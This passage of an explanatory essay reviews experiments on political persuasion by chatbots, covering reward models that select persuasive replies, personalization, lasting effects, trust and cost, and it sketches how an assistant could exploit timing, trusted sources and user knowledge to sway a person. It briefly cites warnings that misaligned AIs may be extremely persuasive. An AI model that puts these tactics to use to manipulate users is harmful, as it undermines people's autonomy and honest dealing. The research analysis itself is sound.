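A persuader may also lack evidence about which arguments work. The reward models in the 2025 study provided some of this evidence. To build them, the researchers cut off each of 56,283 earlier conversations at successive points and trained GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would have changed by the end. They also trained it to predict the person's next reply, whether the person would mark the latest message as compelling, and how they would rate the conversation. They added these tasks to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the opinion data.

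When a reward model chose among the chatbot's draft replies, two open Llama models became 2.3 points more persuasive on average, from a baseline of 7.3. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Frontier models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

Participants were randomly assigned to get replies chosen this way, so the choice of replies caused the gain. The reward model could therefore predict, to some extent, which replies change people's minds. It is less clear whether it learned this from the outcome data. The reward model started as GPT-4o, which might have been good at picking the best of 12 Llama drafts without extra training, and the study had no condition to check this. In the last experiment, the reward model also raised the effect of GPT-4.5, a larger model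 than GPT-4o, from 10.5 to 11.8 points, which is better evidence that the outcome data helped.

The researchers also trained Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations, but this made them barely more persuasive. One possible reason is that a conversation can look successful because the person was unusually receptive that day, so the models learned to imitate replies that weren't necessarily persuasive. The reward model, by contrast, also learned from failures and always compared replies to the same person at the same moment.

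Most of the reward model's effect on persuasion seems not to have depended on the person's profile. According to the methods section of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the researchers randomized whether the reward model was given the profile. In the Llama conversations, profiles added about 0.9 points when the reward model chose the replies and about 0.15 when it didn't. By these figures, the reward model added roughly 2 points without profiles and 2.7 with them. In the last experiment, which used frontier models, the pattern was reversed, with profiles adding 0.8 points without the reward model and 0.35 with it. Together, the experiments give no clear sign that the reward model learned which replies suit which kinds of people.

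Even without a profile, the reward model had everything the person had said so far as input, so it could have favoured replies that answered their concerns. It did more than choose the replies with the most facts, because the Llama models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation with it. At 0.3 points per claim, that would explain about 0.35 of the 2.3 points. Participants also said they had learned more, which suggests that the chosen replies contained more useful facts or explained them better.

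Professional canvassers have had a similar kind of training. The 19 canvassers whom Hackenburg and colleagues recruited from a UK firm had held a median of about 10,000 conversations, but the AI beat them by 5.9 points, almost exactly its lead over the debaters. Their experience may not have carried over to typed debates about policy. Coached debaters came about 2 points closer to the AI than uncoached ones, though their messages were only five words longer. They were getting feedback on their persuasiveness for the first time and may have learned which arguments worked, but the coaching tool also showed them the AI's replies, which they could have copied.

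Better methods might still find more differences in what persuades each person. *AI Companion Piece* guesses that personalization is "still in its infancy", and reports that Kobi Hackenburg, who led both studies, agrees. For example, the reward model would have more room to personalize if it could choose between a factual reply and a story for each person.

### Existing beliefs and resistance

People changed their views in these experiments even when they strongly opposed the policy. In the 2025 study, conversations moved participants by an average of 9.4 points overall, and moved those who initially disagreed with the policy by 15.2 points. Opponents have more room to move up the scale, but many remain opposed afterwards. For example, someone who goes from 25 to 40 has changed a lot but would probably still vote no.

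The participants could also have been persuaded further than they were in the ordinary conversations. When the researchers chose the combinations of model, instruction and training that they expected to work best, the average effect rose to 15.9 points, and to 26.1 among people who had disagreed. If existing beliefs had been the main obstacle in the ordinary conversations, a better chatbot couldn't have added so much. Beliefs tied to religion or livelihood may be harder to shift than views on the policy questions in these studies.

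People can also resist by *counterarguing*, or thinking of objections as they read. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to do this. A user model could help a persuader answer Ana's objections before she raises them, though mainly in a leaflet or an email, where she can't reply.

### Trust

Participants in the 2026 study were poor at noticing when a persuader was unreliable. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly the participant felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Warning people that they are dealing with AI may not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, which fits what Boissin and colleagues found with debunking conversations.

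These results come from conversations between strangers. A friend or a doctor may have a kind of influence that a stranger can't match by offering more facts. An assistant Ana has relied on for years might influence her more like a doctor than a stranger, but neither of Hackenburg's studies tested this.

A better user model could help a persuader gain trust even when it doesn't help them choose an argument. If a persuader knows that Ana distrusts environmental campaigners but respects her farmers' union, they could cite the union for the same fact about fuel rebates. Her opinion of the tax is only indirect evidence of whom she trusts. An experiment could easily test whether the source matters by keeping the facts the same and randomizing whether they come from a source the person has said they trust.

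### How long the change lasts

Much of a conversation's persuasive effect disappears within weeks. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later.

| | Right after the conversation | Five to ten months later (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
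| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |

If the effect kept shrinking by 60% every month, almost none would be left after ten months. It therefore seems to fade quickly at first and more slowly later, although the one-month and ten-month figures come from different models and participants.

Psychologists have found that changes of opinion tend to fade faster when people haven't thought carefully about the arguments. If the AI had persuaded people by overwhelming them before they could think, its effect should have faded faster than that of human persuaders. But the AI kept 14% of its effect, compared with 5% for humans, so there is no sign that it worked this way.

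Changes in behaviour may last no longer than changes in opinion. In another of the experiments, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised them by 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

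Knowing when someone will decide could therefore matter far more than knowing which argument suits them. By the figures in the table, a conversation with the AI just before Ana decides has 11 points more effect than the same conversation many months earlier, which is about 25 times what a stored profile added. A user model doesn't help with timing in an election, because everyone knows the date. But a company that can tell from Ana's messages that she is about to replace her boiler knows when to bring up carbon prices.

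A persuader could also repeat the conversation. An assistant that remembers which arguments Ana found convincing could remind her of them or move on to new ones. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

### Getting someone to listen

All these effects depend on people taking part in the conversation. Participants in the 2025 study could leave after two exchanges without losing their pay, but they stayed for seven on average. That suggests they found the conversations interesting, though they had already signed up for a paid study. In the 2026 study, the policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would give a political campaign that much time.

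Simon cites work by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods, including the cost of reaching people. A chatbot conversation itself costs very little, so most of the $48 to $75 presumably goes to getting people to have one. If a stored profile makes each conversation 5% more persuasive, as in the 2025 study, it lowers the cost from $48 to about $46. If the profile instead doubled the share of people willing to talk, it could cut the cost nearly in half.

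So a user model might help more with getting Ana to listen than with choosing what to tell her. It could show which subjects interest her, when she has time and what would make her open a message. None of these studies tested that, because their participants had already agreed to talk.

An assistant doesn't have to win the attention of people who already use it every day. If Ana asks it why her heating bill went up, she has chosen both the subject and the moment, and she will probably read the answer. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* warns of a larger advantage for much more powerful systems in much wider use. People may be unable to avoid AI persuasion even if they try, because it could also target their friends and shape what they see on social media.
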